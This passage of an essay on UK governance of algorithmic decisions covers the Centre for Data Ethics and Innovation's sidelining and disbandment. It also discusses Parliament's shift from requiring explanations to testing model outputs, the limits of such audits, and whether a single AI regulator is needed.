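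According to Civil Service World, the Government declined that September to make studying audit tools the Centre's first task, but expected the Centre to share good practice. In 2020 the Centre published a long review of bias in algorithmic decisions, which recommended that public bodies be required to be open about algorithms that significantly influence important decisions. The Centre also helped develop the transparency standard.

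The Centre never became independent. In September 2021 the minister John Whittingdale announced that it would not get a statutory basis or report separately to Parliament. His statement, in UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), gave it the primary role of "operationalising government's data and AI policy". A body with that role is poorly placed to criticise the policy.

The Centre's advisory board closed on 9 September 2023. The Record reported that there had been no public announcement. The Government said that the members' fixed terms had ended (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023). According to Computer Weekly, former members told a reporter that the Government's attitude had shifted under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state.

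In February 2024 the Centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. It had the equivalent of about 33 full-time staff that spring. In January 2025 the Government divided the unit's work between three parts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The unit announced the change in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) and argued that it would put specialists closer to the people adopting the technology. A minister later confirmed that the department had "disbanded" the unit as a separate directorate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

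Officials are still working on transparency and on methods of testing AI. But no one ever set up the independent body that was supposed to compare audits, codes and ethics boards and tell Parliament which of them worked.

### Should testing replace explanation?

MPs changed their minds about opaque systems. In August 2023 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had replaced the earlier committee, published an interim report on the governance of AI that listed twelve challenges. One was the "black box challenge", that some systems' results cannot be explained. The committee's final report, in May 2024, recommended accepting that the workings of some models will remain unexplainable and focusing on testing their outputs.

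In 2018 the earlier committee wanted "a combination of explanation and as much transparency as possible" wherever algorithms might seriously harm people. It also recommended audits, but alongside explanations. The 2024 report came closer to Nicola Blackwood's suggestion in 2016 that people might trust a process of verification without understanding the algorithm.

Testing a system's outputs has considerable advantages. Regulators approve drugs on the strength of trials, even when nobody fully knows how the drugs work. An output test works equally well on a model with three weights or three billion, and the supplier does not have to reveal trade secrets. The results are also harder to dispute than an explanation. Two experts may calculate different SHAP values for the same loan refusal, but if they agree on who would have repaid, they will count the same 140 people.

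The comparison with drugs also suggests a weakness in the policy, because a drug trial follows the patients who did not get the drug, while a lender loses track of the people it turns down. A test can also have the same flaw as the system, which is why testing on past patients would not have caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma.

An auditor must also decide which groups to compare. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, many with few people in them. Even if the system treats all 40 alike, about two will look different by chance at the usual 95 per cent level. If the auditor tests only sex and race, as in New York, she will not find discrimination against disabled people.

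The committee's advice seems right for a regulator deciding whether a bank may keep using a model, but it does not help the woman the bank refused. If she is told that the model is wrong about only 5 per cent of creditworthy people, she still does not know whether it was wrong about her, or which entry on her file to dispute.

### Who should do the testing?

The 2018 committee wanted the ICO and the Centre to examine how well existing regulators were overseeing algorithms, and to guide those regulators in doing more. It did not ask for a new regulator. Governments since have mostly kept to this approach, leaving lending to the FCA and medical software to the medicines regulator. In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee doubted that regulators could afford the work, and thought the £10 million the Government had offered them to prepare for AI was clearly insufficient.

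In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, went further and called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator could help in areas such as recruitment, which has no dedicated regulator as lending has in the FCA. A rejected candidate may have to choose between the ICO, which deals with her data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which deals with discrimination. A single body could also employ enough specialists to test large models, so that small regulators would not each have to recruit their own.

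On the other hand, finding the lender's fault takes knowledge of lending as well as statistics. Somebody at the FCA is more likely than a general AI expert to ask whether the payment records are right. A sensible compromise would be a central team of testers that the sector regulators could call on.

Either arrangement would need powers that New York's officials lacked. *Null Compliance* reports that the law there gave them no power to investigate without a complaint and no central collection of audits to examine. To help the second applicant, a British regulator would need the power to demand the lender's predictions and results without waiting for her to complain. To learn how many of the rejected applicants were creditworthy, it might also have to make the lender give loans to a random few of them.
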